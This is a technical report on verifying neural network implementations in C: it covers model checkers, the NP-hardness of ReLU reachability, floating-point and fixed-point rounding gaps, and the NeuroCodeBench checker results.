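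The result for simplification is the most dramatic, but it may have more to do with loops than with formulas. Sena and colleagues note that without simplification ESBMC always unwinds loops up to its limit, and the command line they print sets no limit. If the test files contained loops, as the neuron function in the paper does, ESBMC could have kept copying loop bodies until it ran out of memory.

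Constant propagation carries known input values through the network. It made no difference because these properties leave every input free. It should matter more for properties that fix some inputs, such as those of the Hopfield networks.

Frama-C's intervals helped only with safe tasks. This is plausible because the solver has to exclude every candidate in a safe task, so narrower ranges save more work there than in an unsafe task, where it needs only one solution and may find it early. The study partly attributes the small effect of ESBMC's own analysis to the fact that it handled only integer variables at the time.

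Incremental solving gave disappointing results. With this method, the checker keeps one formula in the solver, adds and removes parts of it, and reuses the lemmas from earlier queries. During translation it can check, for instance, whether ua < 0 is possible, and drop the ReLU if not. The many extra queries seem to have taken more time than they saved. Sena and colleagues suspected that the method might help with a series of properties of one network, but they did not test this. The search for the tightest bound is such a series, because only the number in the assertion changes from query to query.

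Yices was the fastest solver on most tasks, sometimes by two orders of magnitude. Bitwuzla and Boolector were almost equal, and Z3 failed to complete most of the runs. These rankings are five years old and apply to bit-vector formulas from fixed-point code, so they do not show which solver is best for floating-point networks today. If a query is slow, it is worth trying another solver, since switching usually takes one command-line option.

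The study did not measure rebalancing separately. It compared a network written with loops with the same network with its sums already paired up. The verdicts agreed on all tasks but one, which timed out in the paired version. The run times hardly differed, probably because ESBMC reorders the sums anyway.

The precision of the lookup tables also had a large effect. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, all 156 tasks finished. With three, 66 did not, and these were all 62 of the tasks that had been unsafe and 4 of the 94 that had been safe. Sena and colleagues attribute the failures to the heavier computation, which does not explain why almost all of them were on unsafe tasks. A coarse table can also change the verdict, as one property was unsafe with one decimal place but safe with two.

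### Why the problem is hard in general

Better engineering can move the limit, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some limit. The general problem behind every such query is to decide whether a ReLU network on real numbers has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, and this problem is NP-complete.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such a method.

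In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) use the list of active ReLUs as the certificate for a "yes". Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and finding an input is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the false bound out ≤ 4, the certificate would be "a inactive, b active". The input must then lie in the square and satisfy 2x − 3y ≤ 0, x + 4y ≥ 0 and x + 4y > 4, as (1, 1) does. The first published proof, by Katz and colleagues, used the input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that inputs are real numbers, and that the proof did not show that a suitable one could always be written in few digits.

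The ReLUs make the problem difficult. A network without ReLUs requires solving a single linear program, while a network with ten requires solving at most 1,024, however many inputs it has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

Proving a bound means showing that no violation exists. Bollig shows that deciding this is coNP-complete. Problems in the class coNP have a short certificate for every "no" answer, so a false bound always has a short refutation, but nobody knows whether every true bound has a short proof.

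### Turning a Boolean formula into a network

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability. It turns any Boolean formula into a network, so a fast method for checking networks would also decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Manino and colleagues use a version of this construction in their Boolean-formula benchmarks.

Take the formula

(p or q) and (not p or not q)

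It has two clauses and is true exactly when one of p and q is true and the other false. In the network, p and q are inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not p" is 1 − p. Each clause gets a neuron that is 1 if the clause is violated and 0 if it holds:

v₁ = ReLU(1 − p − q)
v₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q)) = ReLU(p + q − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − v₁ − v₂. It equals 1 only if neither clause is violated.

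This works as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but an input region made of linear inequalities cannot exclude the values in between. The network has to do that itself. For each input it computes

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

Up to x = 0.5 the ReLU is zero and the expression equals x, so it is zero only at x = 0. Above 0.5 it equals 1 − x, which is zero only at x = 1. The second output adds up these expressions:

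y₂ = p − ReLU(2p − 1) + q − ReLU(2q − 1)

The formula has a solution exactly if some input in the square gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0:

| p | q | v₁ | v₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows are the two solutions. In the last row both clauses seem to hold, but y₂ shows that the input is neither true nor false. This check also requires the inputs to be between 0 and 1, because outside that range the expressions become negative and can cancel. For example, p = 0.5 and q = 1.5 would give y₂ = 0.

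The assertion in the harness is then:

```c
assert(!(y1 >= 1.0f && y2 <= 0.0f));
```

For this formula the checker should report "unsafe" and print an input such as p = 1 and q = 0.

The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) corrects an earlier one. The original proof required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a very small ε, and this was meant to hold only near 0 and near 1. As Manino and colleagues point out, it holds everywhere between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for instance, both ReLUs are zero.

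The mistake can make an unsolvable formula look solvable. If we add the clauses (p or not q) and (not p or q) to the example, each of the four combinations of true and false violates one clause, so the formula has no solution. Yet p = q = 0.5 violates none of the four neurons' conditions, y₁ is 1, and the input passes the old test. With the corrected test, y₂ is 1 and the input fails.

Sälzer and Lange had already published a different repair in 2021. They require ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0.5, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. They also report that an extended version of the original paper fixes this part of the proof. The theorem was never in serious doubt, but anyone who builds test cases from the first version would get wrong expected verdicts.

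Their repair leads to a network with a single hidden layer and a single output. For the two-clause example it computes

out = |p − 0.5| + |q − 0.5| − v₁ − v₂

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. On the square, the first two terms add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only at the corners. The output therefore reaches 1 exactly if some corner violates no clause. With the two original clauses this happens at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With all four clauses the output never exceeds 0. The assertion `out < 1.0f` is thus true, over the reals, exactly when the formula has no solution. In a formula with n variables the threshold is n/2, and the argument is the same. An ordinary output bound on a network with one hidden layer can therefore be as hard to prove as any Boolean formula is to refute.

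The general problem remains NP-hard under some other restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks in which every ReLU has only one input, and for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set of three numbers (one positive, one negative and zero). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows the same for networks made only of ReLUs in which no neuron has more than two inputs with non-zero weights.

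The benchmark formulas have between 5 and 144 variables, and up to six times as many clauses. Manino and colleagues build a formula with a solution by choosing the solution first and then adding random clauses that it satisfies. They build a formula without a solution by starting from the contradiction "p and not p" and repeatedly replacing a clause C with the two clauses "C or z" and "C or not z". The two clauses are together equivalent to C, so the formula stays contradictory, but the contradiction becomes harder to spot. Splitting both p and not p on q gives the four-clause example. Each clause needs one hidden neuron and each variable needs two, so the formula with 21 variables and 126 clauses becomes the layer of 168 neurons mentioned earlier.

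### From the worst case to a given network

NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network can still be easy to check. A network built from a Boolean formula is designed to leave its ReLUs undecided, but in the running example, interval analysis settled one of the two ReLUs and left two easy cases. If the input region is small, many ReLUs in a trained network may keep the same state throughout it, and the checker doesn't need to search over those. Sena and colleagues suspected that the number of active neurons and the size of the region predict checking time better than the number of bits does.

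Machine arithmetic can make verification harder or easier in theory than real arithmetic does. For networks that compute with short integers or fixed-point numbers, Sena and colleagues cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is a class of problems that contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. For networks with sigmoid and tanh on real numbers, there may be no algorithm that can decide every question. Bollig shows that general statements about networks with ReLU, a logarithmic variant of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are equivalent to statements about real numbers with exponentials, and as of April 2026 nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide all of those. A C program with `float` inputs avoids that problem because it has only finitely many inputs.

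## Which arithmetic the proof is about

The weights 2, −3, 1 and 4 define three different functions, depending on the kind of number the network computes with. With real numbers, they define the formula from the hand proof. With 32-bit `float` variables, they define the C program, which rounds after almost every operation. Many small devices instead use fixed-point numbers, which round differently. The three functions usually agree closely, but a bound that holds for one can fail for another.

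### How floats round

A `float` holds 24 significant binary digits and an exponent, so the gap between neighbouring floats grows with their size. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is about 0.00000006, and between 4 and 8 it is about 0.0000005. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 upwards it is at least 2, so 16,777,217 is not a `float`. After each operation the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest `float`. If the result is halfway between two floats, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

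Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequences with the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In real arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 is halfway between the representable numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and rounds to 2²⁴, so the final result is 0. Double precision (64 bits) has 53 significant bits, enough to give 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Every neuron computes a sum, so its output can depend on the order of the additions.

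### One requirement, three answers

Sena and colleagues require the network in their running example to satisfy out ≥ 2.7 when x = 0.749 and y = 0.498. In real arithmetic, a is 1.498 − 1.494 = 0.004 and b is 0.749 + 1.992 = 2.741. The output is 2.745, which meets the requirement. The `float` program gives the same value to within a millionth.

With six binary digits after the point, every number is a whole number of 64ths. Neither input is, since 0.749 is 47.936/64 and 0.498 is 31.872/64, so the device has to replace them. It can drop the extra digits (truncation) or round to the nearest 64th:

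| | x | y | a | b | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 |
| 64ths, truncated | 47/64 | 31/64 | 1/64 | 171/64 | 172/64 = 2.6875 |
| 64ths, rounded to nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 0 | 176/64 | 176/64 = 2.75 |

The output violates the requirement under truncation but satisfies it under rounding to nearest. The 2021 paper gives the fixed-point output as 2.6867. This can't be exact, because it is not a multiple of 1/64, but it is close to the truncated result and also violates the requirement.

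In C, a fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale:

```c
int network_fixed(int x, int y)     /* all values in 64ths */
{
    int ua = 2 * x - 3 * y;
    int ub = x + 4 * y;
    int a = ua < 0 ? 0 : ua;
    int b = ub < 0 ? 0 : ub;
    return a + b;
}
```

`network_fixed(47, 31)` returns 172. Once the inputs are converted, this function introduces no further rounding errors, because its weights are whole numbers. Most trained weights are not whole numbers, and a weight of 0.3 would become 19/64, or about 0.297. Multiplying two numbers with six fractional bits also gives a product with twelve, so the program would have to shorten the result after every multiplication. Sena and colleagues replace the operators `+` and `*` with functions that do this, so that the checker analyses the same rounding that the device performs.

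The bound of 5 holds in all three arithmetics. In 64ths, each input can take only 65 values between 0 and 1, and a loop over all 4,225 pairs would find a maximum of 320/64 = 5. In `float` arithmetic, x + 4y can't round to anything above 5, because 5 is a `float`.

### Too few integer bits

A fixed-point format also limits how large a number can be. Sena and colleagues write ⟨k, l⟩ for a format with k bits for the sign and whole part and l bits for the fraction. Their example uses ⟨4, 6⟩, which covers −8 to just under 8, enough for every value in the network.

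With ⟨3, 6⟩ the range is −4 to just under 4, and the weight 4 no longer fits. In arithmetic that wraps around, 4 becomes −4. The device then computes ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x − 4y), which is 0 at (1, 1) instead of 5. On the permitted inputs this function lies between 0 and 3, so the assertion that `out` lies between 0 and 5 still holds. A checker would correctly report "safe" even though overflow has changed the function the network computes. The harness therefore needs separate assertions that every weight and intermediate result fits the format.

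The same paper warns about this with an example of values from −15.5 to 15.5 in the format ⟨2, 2⟩. It gives 3.75 as the largest number that fits, but by its own definition the sign uses one of the two leading bits, so the limit is 1.75. The format it recommends, ⟨5, 2⟩, reaches 15.75, which is enough.

### A function that should never decrease

Rounding can also break a property that is obvious from the formula. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases over the real numbers, but in the earlier example from Manino and colleagues, the C version returns a smaller value for 15.00000286102294921875 than for 15.

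The cause is that the spacing between floats doubles at 16. Just above 15, the gap is e = 2⁻²⁰. The larger input is 15 + 3e, so the denominator should be 16 + 3e. Above 16 the gap is 2e, so 16 + 3e lies halfway between two floats, and it rounds up to 16 + 4e. The numerator has grown by 3e and the denominator by 4e, which is just enough to reduce the quotient to the next lower `float`.

A drop of 0.00000006 rarely matters by itself. In 2023, Manino and colleagues had shown another pair for which the function, compiled with different settings, drops by twice as much. In a whole network, later layers can enlarge such errors or cancel them out.

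### Proofs that do not carry over

This is the main argument for checking the code instead of the formula. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the two the implementation gap. They point out that ONNX, the format most of these verifiers read, does not specify the order of operations, so an ONNX file does not determine the output of a floating-point implementation.

The gap shows up in ordinary benchmarks. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for dedicated network verifiers, includes robot_11, a ReLU network with five inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and five outputs. Five verifiers (αβ-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet and Peregrinn) returned counterexamples to its property. Manino and colleagues translated the network into C with onnx2c, compiled it with MinGW-w64 and ran it on the five counterexamples, and none violated the property. The C program may still violate the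 property on some other input, but these counterexamples are no evidence that it does.

Such cases seem to be rare. When Manino and colleagues converted two groups of VNN-COMP benchmarks to C, they had to drop only 2 of the 208 properties with counterexamples, because all the counterexamples for those 2 failed in C. One of the dropped properties is about the robot network and also had five counterexamples, so it is probably the same case. The benchmark adopts the real-valued verdicts for the 125 properties that the competition's tools had found safe, since these had no counterexamples to run.

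### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output on real numbers, and practically sound if they contain the output of the deployed program. They prove that the standard bounding methods can have the first property without the second, and a sum of constants is enough to show it. Take

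1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴

A careful interval analysis in single precision rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. From left to right, though, nothing needs rounding, since 2 and 2²⁴ + 2 are both floats, so the analysis returns the interval from 2 to 2. That is correct for real numbers, but if the deployed program starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones afterwards, rounding removes each of them and the result is 0.

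The interval contains the deployed result if the analysis adds in the same order as the program and uses the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that if the program may add in any order, there is always a combination of inputs and orders for which the interval misses a possible result. Sorting the numbers by size does not solve this. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard. More elaborate methods, which carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, have the same weakness on such sums.

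They then built networks that exploit it. A detector neuron with constant inputs computes a sum of this kind, and its result decides whether a handwritten-digit classifier works normally or gives wrong answers. One of these networks had the following accuracy, depending on the software library (PyTorch or Flux), the processor and the number of images processed together:

| | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
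|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights are the same in all eight cases. In PyTorch on a GPU, processing ten images at once is enough to turn a useless classifier into a good one.

The team ran eight dedicated verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the hidden behaviour in this network, which was designed to be easy for them. Four detected it in a harder network, and none detected it in the hardest network or in one that misbehaves only at a particular precision. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments, so the verifiers' failure there concerns an order of additions that is possible but that nobody observed. These results don't make the verifiers wrong about real numbers, but anyone who accepts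 a network from a stranger could receive a harmful program along with a valid proof.

### How much rounding matters without an attacker

Most users train their own networks, and for them the question is whether ordinary weights cause the same trouble. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this for a fast kind of robustness proof. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the network's margin can change per unit of change in the input. The margin m is the winning class's score minus another class's score. If

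m > L × ε

for every other class, then no input within distance ε can change the answer. L is usually a generous overestimate, so one might hope that it leaves enough room for rounding.

A proof about exact arithmetic does not always hold for a network that runs in `float`. Murray took a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof, and searched for pairs of inputs that contradict its certificates when the network runs in `float`. The search found such pairs for all three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people use in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on ordinary 8-bit images found none.

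Murray then added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network, and adjusted the output layer's biases to cancel it. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In `float` arithmetic, the large intermediate values produce rounding errors about a million times larger, which remain after the cancellation. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the attack found a permitted image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

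A proof in real arithmetic about an ordinary network will usually be correct for the program too, at least when the property holds by a comfortable margin. If the weights are unusual, it may not be, and the proof can't reveal this because it ignores rounding errors.

### The same objection to a proof about C

A C program specifies much more of the arithmetic than a formula does, but not all of it. A checker typically assumes that the processor performs the operations in the order written and rounds each result separately to a `float`. If the compiled program does something else, the proof does not apply to it.

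The most likely cause is the fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that computes p × q + r and rounds only once, at the end. It is faster and usually more accurate than rounding after each operation, but it can give a different result. In the running example, let x = 0.75 + 2⁻²³ and y = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, both of which are floats. The exact value of 3y is 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻²⁴, which lies halfway between two floats and rounds up to 1.5 + 4 × 2⁻²⁴. This equals 2x, so `ua` is 0 with separate rounding. If the compiler fuses the multiplication by −3 with the addition, 3y is never rounded and `ua` is 2⁻²⁴, so the ReLU is active in one build and inactive in the other. If the compiler fuses the multiplication by 2 instead, `ua` is 0 again. The final output is the same in all three cases because the difference disappears when the program adds b, but another network might amplify it.

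This can happen without any special option. *Should -ffp-contract=off the default on GCC?*, a post to the GCC mailing list, quotes documentation that gives `-ffp-contract=fast` as the default, which allows fusing wherever the processor supports it. The post demonstrates this on 64-bit ARM and notes that the compilers Clang and MSVC fused the same code only with their fast-maths options. GCC's *Floating Point* page says its rules for fusing are "subject to change". The same C file can therefore give different results on a laptop and on the device, or after a compiler update.

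Reordering is a bigger change. GCC does it under `-ffast-math`, the option that onnx2c's documentation recommends for speed. Parallel hardware also reorders a long sum by splitting it into parts and adding the partial results. Cordeiro and colleagues mention machine learning software that picks an algorithm while the program runs, such as one of several methods for convolution, a common operation in image networks. The accuracies in the table above vary for reasons like these.

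Two processor settings also matter. Some systems calculate with more digits than a `float` has and round later, which changes the result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from 0 to 1. Others set numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude to zero. Murray ran the networks in NumPy rather than TensorFlow because TensorFlow does this for 32-bit floats.

### What the standards promise

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add, meaning that each operation must return the exact result, rounded. The standard only recommends functions such as the exponential and the sine, but a language that includes them under the standard must round them correctly too.

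The C standard is looser. The 1999 version, which Manino and colleagues quote, leaves the accuracy of `+`, `-`, `*`, `/` and the functions in `math.h` to each implementation. An implementation has to document its choice, and an older edition of GCC's manual lists the accuracy of the library functions as "unknown." Basic arithmetic is better specified in practice, because GCC follows an optional annex that ties C to IEEE 754. C23, the 2023 version, is intended to bring `math.h` into line with IEEE 754 as well.

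A ReLU network needs only multiplication, addition and comparison, so this problem mostly doesn't affect it. A network with sigmoids calls `expf` or `tanhf`, and two libraries may return neighbouring floats for the same input. Even with a single library, `1.0f / (1.0f + expf(-x))` and `0.5f * tanhf(0.5f * x) + 0.5f` may round to different `float` values, although both formulas equal the sigmoid on real numbers.

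### Fixing the compiler and the target

One option is to make the checker's assumptions true. With GCC, this means compiling with `-ffp-contract=off` and without `-ffast-math`, and running the network on a single thread. Newer C features may eventually let programmers specify this in the source file. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) defines compiler instructions such as `FP_ALLOW_ASSOCIATIVE_LAW` and `FP_ALLOW_CONTRACT_FMA`, which switch reordering and fusing on or off in compilers that implement them.

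Library functions can be included in the program as source code, so that the device and the checker use the same version. Two candidates are MUSL, a small C library, and CORE-MATH, a collection of correctly rounded functions. According to Manino and colleagues, MUSL guarantees correct rounding only for `sqrtf`, with small errors promised for its other functions. Those errors are acceptable here because the proof is about the values the function actually returns, even if they are slightly inaccurate. CORE-MATH has no square root, and its `sinf` and `cosf` use 128-bit numbers that most checkers do not support. Adding library code also affects how many programs a checker can settle, and a lookup table avoids the need for that code.

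Two of the calculations above can serve as tests on the device. In `float` arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ should give 0, and so should 2x − 3y for the inputs in the fused multiply-add example. The program has to read the numbers at run time, since the compiler might otherwise calculate the answer in advance. A nonzero result proves that an assumption is false, but getting 0 in both tests is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the compiler may treat the network's own code differently. It also helps to compare the network's outputs bit by bit with those of a build known to round as the checker assumes.

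This reply suits the C programs covered in this report. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will have to rely on strong assumptions about where a network runs, and they consider a deterministic environment a great advantage. Straight-line C on a microcontroller comes close to such an environment, unlike a network spread over a GPU.

### Proving with a margin

The other approach is to accept that the order and the rounding may vary, and to prove the bounds with a small margin to spare. On the permitted inputs, the program for the running network rounds at four points, in 3y, the subtraction, x + 4y and a + b. No intermediate result is larger than 5, so each rounding is off by at most 2⁻²², about 0.00000024. The ReLUs don't enlarge these errors, so the output is always within 0.000001 of the real-valued output for the same inputs. Fusing only removes roundings, so a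 margin of 0.000001 covers it too.

Proving out ≥ 2.700001 on real numbers is therefore enough to guarantee out ≥ 2.7 on an input region. A proof about one build can also cover the others. The outputs of two builds differ by at most 0.000002, so proving out ≥ 2.700002 for one build guarantees out ≥ 2.7 for both.

The fixed-point version with truncated inputs needs a much larger margin. Truncation lowers each input by less than 1/64, which lowers the output by less than 5/64, or about 0.078. The real-valued output would have to be at least 2.7 + 5/64, or about 2.778, to guarantee 2.7 on the device. The real-valued output at (0.749, 0.498) is only 2.745, so the requirement could fail there.

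Larger networks need a general formula. For a sum of n products, Murray uses a standard result that limits the rounding error to

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

with u = 2⁻²⁴ for `float`, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. It holds for any order of the additions, as long as nothing overflows, which the method checks first. With 1,000 products the factor is about 0.00006. For 16-bit floats u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 0.63, which is too large to be useful.

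Passing these errors from layer to layer gives a new test for robustness:

m > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here m is the margin that the floating-point network computes at the given input, E₁ bounds the rounding error in m, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the computed margin at any input within distance ε. Both error terms are necessary because the proof converts the computed margin to the real one at the given input, uses L to bound the real margin at the neighbouring input, and then converts that back to a computed margin.

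On handwritten digits, this lowers the share of certified test images only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, because the error limits grow with the inputs, which are large compared with ε. Running the network in double precision as well and measuring how far the two runs differ raises the share to 30.14%. Also measuring the size of the intermediate values in the double-precision run raises it to 32.95%. The method certifies nothing with 16-bit floats. The method also rejects every false certificate from the earlier experiments, including those for the altered networks.

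The method covers ReLU and other activation functions that a processor can compute without rounding, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh for now. Murray's proofs are machine-checked, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program. A margin doesn't help when the network reaches a bound exactly, as it does with out ≤ 5. In that case, one has to raise the bound slightly or prove it for the exact program.

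### Using fixed point

Fixed-point arithmetic removes most of the uncertainty, because the order of the additions no longer matters and the multiplications round only where the program specifies. Szász and colleagues name it as an alternative that allows practically sound verification, and Cordeiro and colleagues say that integer types can ease the problems with ordering and library functions.

Signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the checker should prove that no overflow occurs, even if the additions would be harmless with wrap-around. The two common ways to scale down a product are dividing by 64 and shifting right by six bits. Division rounds towards zero, while the shift usually rounds down, so the results can differ for negative numbers. The checked source and the deployed source have to use the same method.

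Fixed point is also less accurate. With six fractional digits, the running network was off by more than 0.05 at a single point, while the `float` version was off by less than a millionth. More digits reduce the error but need more memory and make the checker handle longer numbers. If the device already uses fixed point, there is little reason to verify the network in any other arithmetic. If it has floating-point hardware, switching to fixed point just to make the proof easier means accepting a less accurate network, or at least retesting whether it is accurate enough.

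## How often checkers answer, and how often they are right

A checker that models every rounding step correctly can still be useless if it runs out of time or contains a bug. For neural network code, the best evidence on both problems comes from NeuroCodeBench, a collection of C programs with known correct verdicts. Manino and colleagues released the first version, with 607 properties, in 2023 and ran six leading checkers on it. All six gave many wrong verdicts compared with the number of right ones. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 came out in October 2025, and further results were added in 2026. On this version, the average checker gave the right verdict for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%.

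### The benchmark and its answers

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has 912 tasks, each a C file with one property to check. Of these, 450 are safe and 462 are unsafe, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. The simplest tasks involve one function, such as `expf`, or one layer with 2 to 10 values. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters (weights and biases).

| Tasks about | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the answers |
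|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | exhaustive testing |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| Networks built from Boolean formulas | 48 | 48 | construction |
| Polynomial networks | 48 | 48 | exhaustive testing |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction and sampling |
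| Probability density networks | 22 | 13 | VNN-COMP, counterexamples replayed |
| Reinforcement learning networks | 103 | 193 | VNN-COMP, counterexamples replayed |

"Construction" means the answer follows from how Manino and colleagues built the task. For example, they know whether a Boolean formula has a solution before they turn it into a network.

Unsafe labels are usually firm, because a known input breaks the assertion when the code runs. Safe labels rest on more assumptions. Those for maths and activation functions assume a library that rounds correctly, and a different library could change some of them. The labels for Hopfield networks rely on monotonicity. Rounding can break this, as it did for SoftSign, but it matters only if the bound lies almost exactly at the output's extreme value. The 125 safe labels in the last two rows come from dedicated verifiers that work with real numbers.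 No checker in the main experiment contradicted a label in those two rows, so doubts about them don't affect the experiment's count of wrong verdicts.

### What eight checkers answered

Manino and colleagues ran eight checkers, using the versions and settings their developers had submitted to SV-COMP 2024. Each task had a limit of 15 GB of memory and 900 seconds of processor time on four cores. Processor time adds up across the cores, so a checker that keeps all four busy reaches the limit in under four minutes.

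| Checker | Right: safe | Right: unsafe | Wrong: safe | Wrong: unsafe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC answered most often and gave 371 right verdicts, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC gave 162 right verdicts and no wrong ones. All five researchers help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified and published the files and results.

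A false alarm, where a checker reports that a safe program is unsafe, wastes a few hours of someone's time, but a false proof, where it reports that an unsafe program is safe, could let a faulty controller into service. Across all eight checkers, 215 of 753 unsafe verdicts (29%) were false alarms, and 10 of 265 safe verdicts (4%) were false proofs. All ten false proofs came from PeSCo, on networks built from Boolean formulas that have a solution.

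Some of the right verdicts were probably luck. On the 58 tasks about maths functions, CBMC gave 22 right verdicts and 33 false alarms. The false alarms were on 33 of the 42 safe tasks, so at most 9 of the right verdicts were "safe" and at least 13 were "unsafe". In total, at least 46 of CBMC's 55 verdicts were "unsafe". A tool that answers "unsafe" this often will be right on most of the unsafe tasks whether or not it has found a real violation.

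Almost all wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread over the full 900 seconds. Almost a third of the inconclusive results also came within seconds. In those cases the checker had apparently rejected the program, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

### Maths functions the checker does not know

Most of the false alarms occur because the C file normally declares math functions such as `expf` and `tanhf` without defining them. CBMC then treats the result of most calls to these functions as a nondeterministic `float`, sometimes within a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for `cosf`.

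Take a sigmoid, which can never exceed 1:

```c
float s = 1.0f / (1.0f + expf(-x));
assert(s <= 1.0f);
```

If the checker assumes `expf` can return any `float`, it can use −0.5 as the result. Then `s` is 1/0.5 = 2 and the assertion fails. The checker reports "unsafe" and prints a value of x, but a real exponential is never negative, so the compiled program will not fail on that input.

This treatment is sound because the arbitrary values include the one the real function returns, so the checker cannot miss a violation. It can still report violations that don't exist. This fits the table, where CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer gave false alarms but no false proofs.

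Some tools can detect when a counterexample depends on such a guess. UAutomizer returned an inconclusive verdict on one task, and its log gives "overapproximation of tanhf" as the reason it could not prove the property. 2LS has a list of unsupported functions and stops when it detects one. CPAchecker often stopped with an error because it did not support a maths function. It also stopped at calls to `memset`, which fills a block of memory, but that error message included the option that enables support. The study kept the competition settings, so a user who reads the log and changes the settings may get further than these results suggest.

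CBMC also gave 24 false alarms on the networks built from Boolean formulas, which use only ReLUs, so maths functions do not explain every false alarm. Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples through the compiled code and found that none broke the assertion, but did not look for the cause. A ReLU network like the running example therefore avoids the main source of false alarms, but it can still trigger them.

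### Supplying the missing functions

The obvious remedy is to give the checker C code for the missing functions, called an operational model. Manino and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once with functions from MUSL and once with those from CORE-MATH. The table gives the number of right and wrong verdicts.

| Checker | No models | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 right, 121 wrong | 354, 25 | 375, 69 |
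| ESBMC | 162 right, 0 wrong | 147, 3 | 131, 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 right, 82 wrong | 123, 5 | 112, 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 right, 10 wrong | 46, 45 | 48, 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 right, 0 wrong | 46, 17 | 39, 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 right, 12 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2LS | 14 right, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 13, 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 right, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

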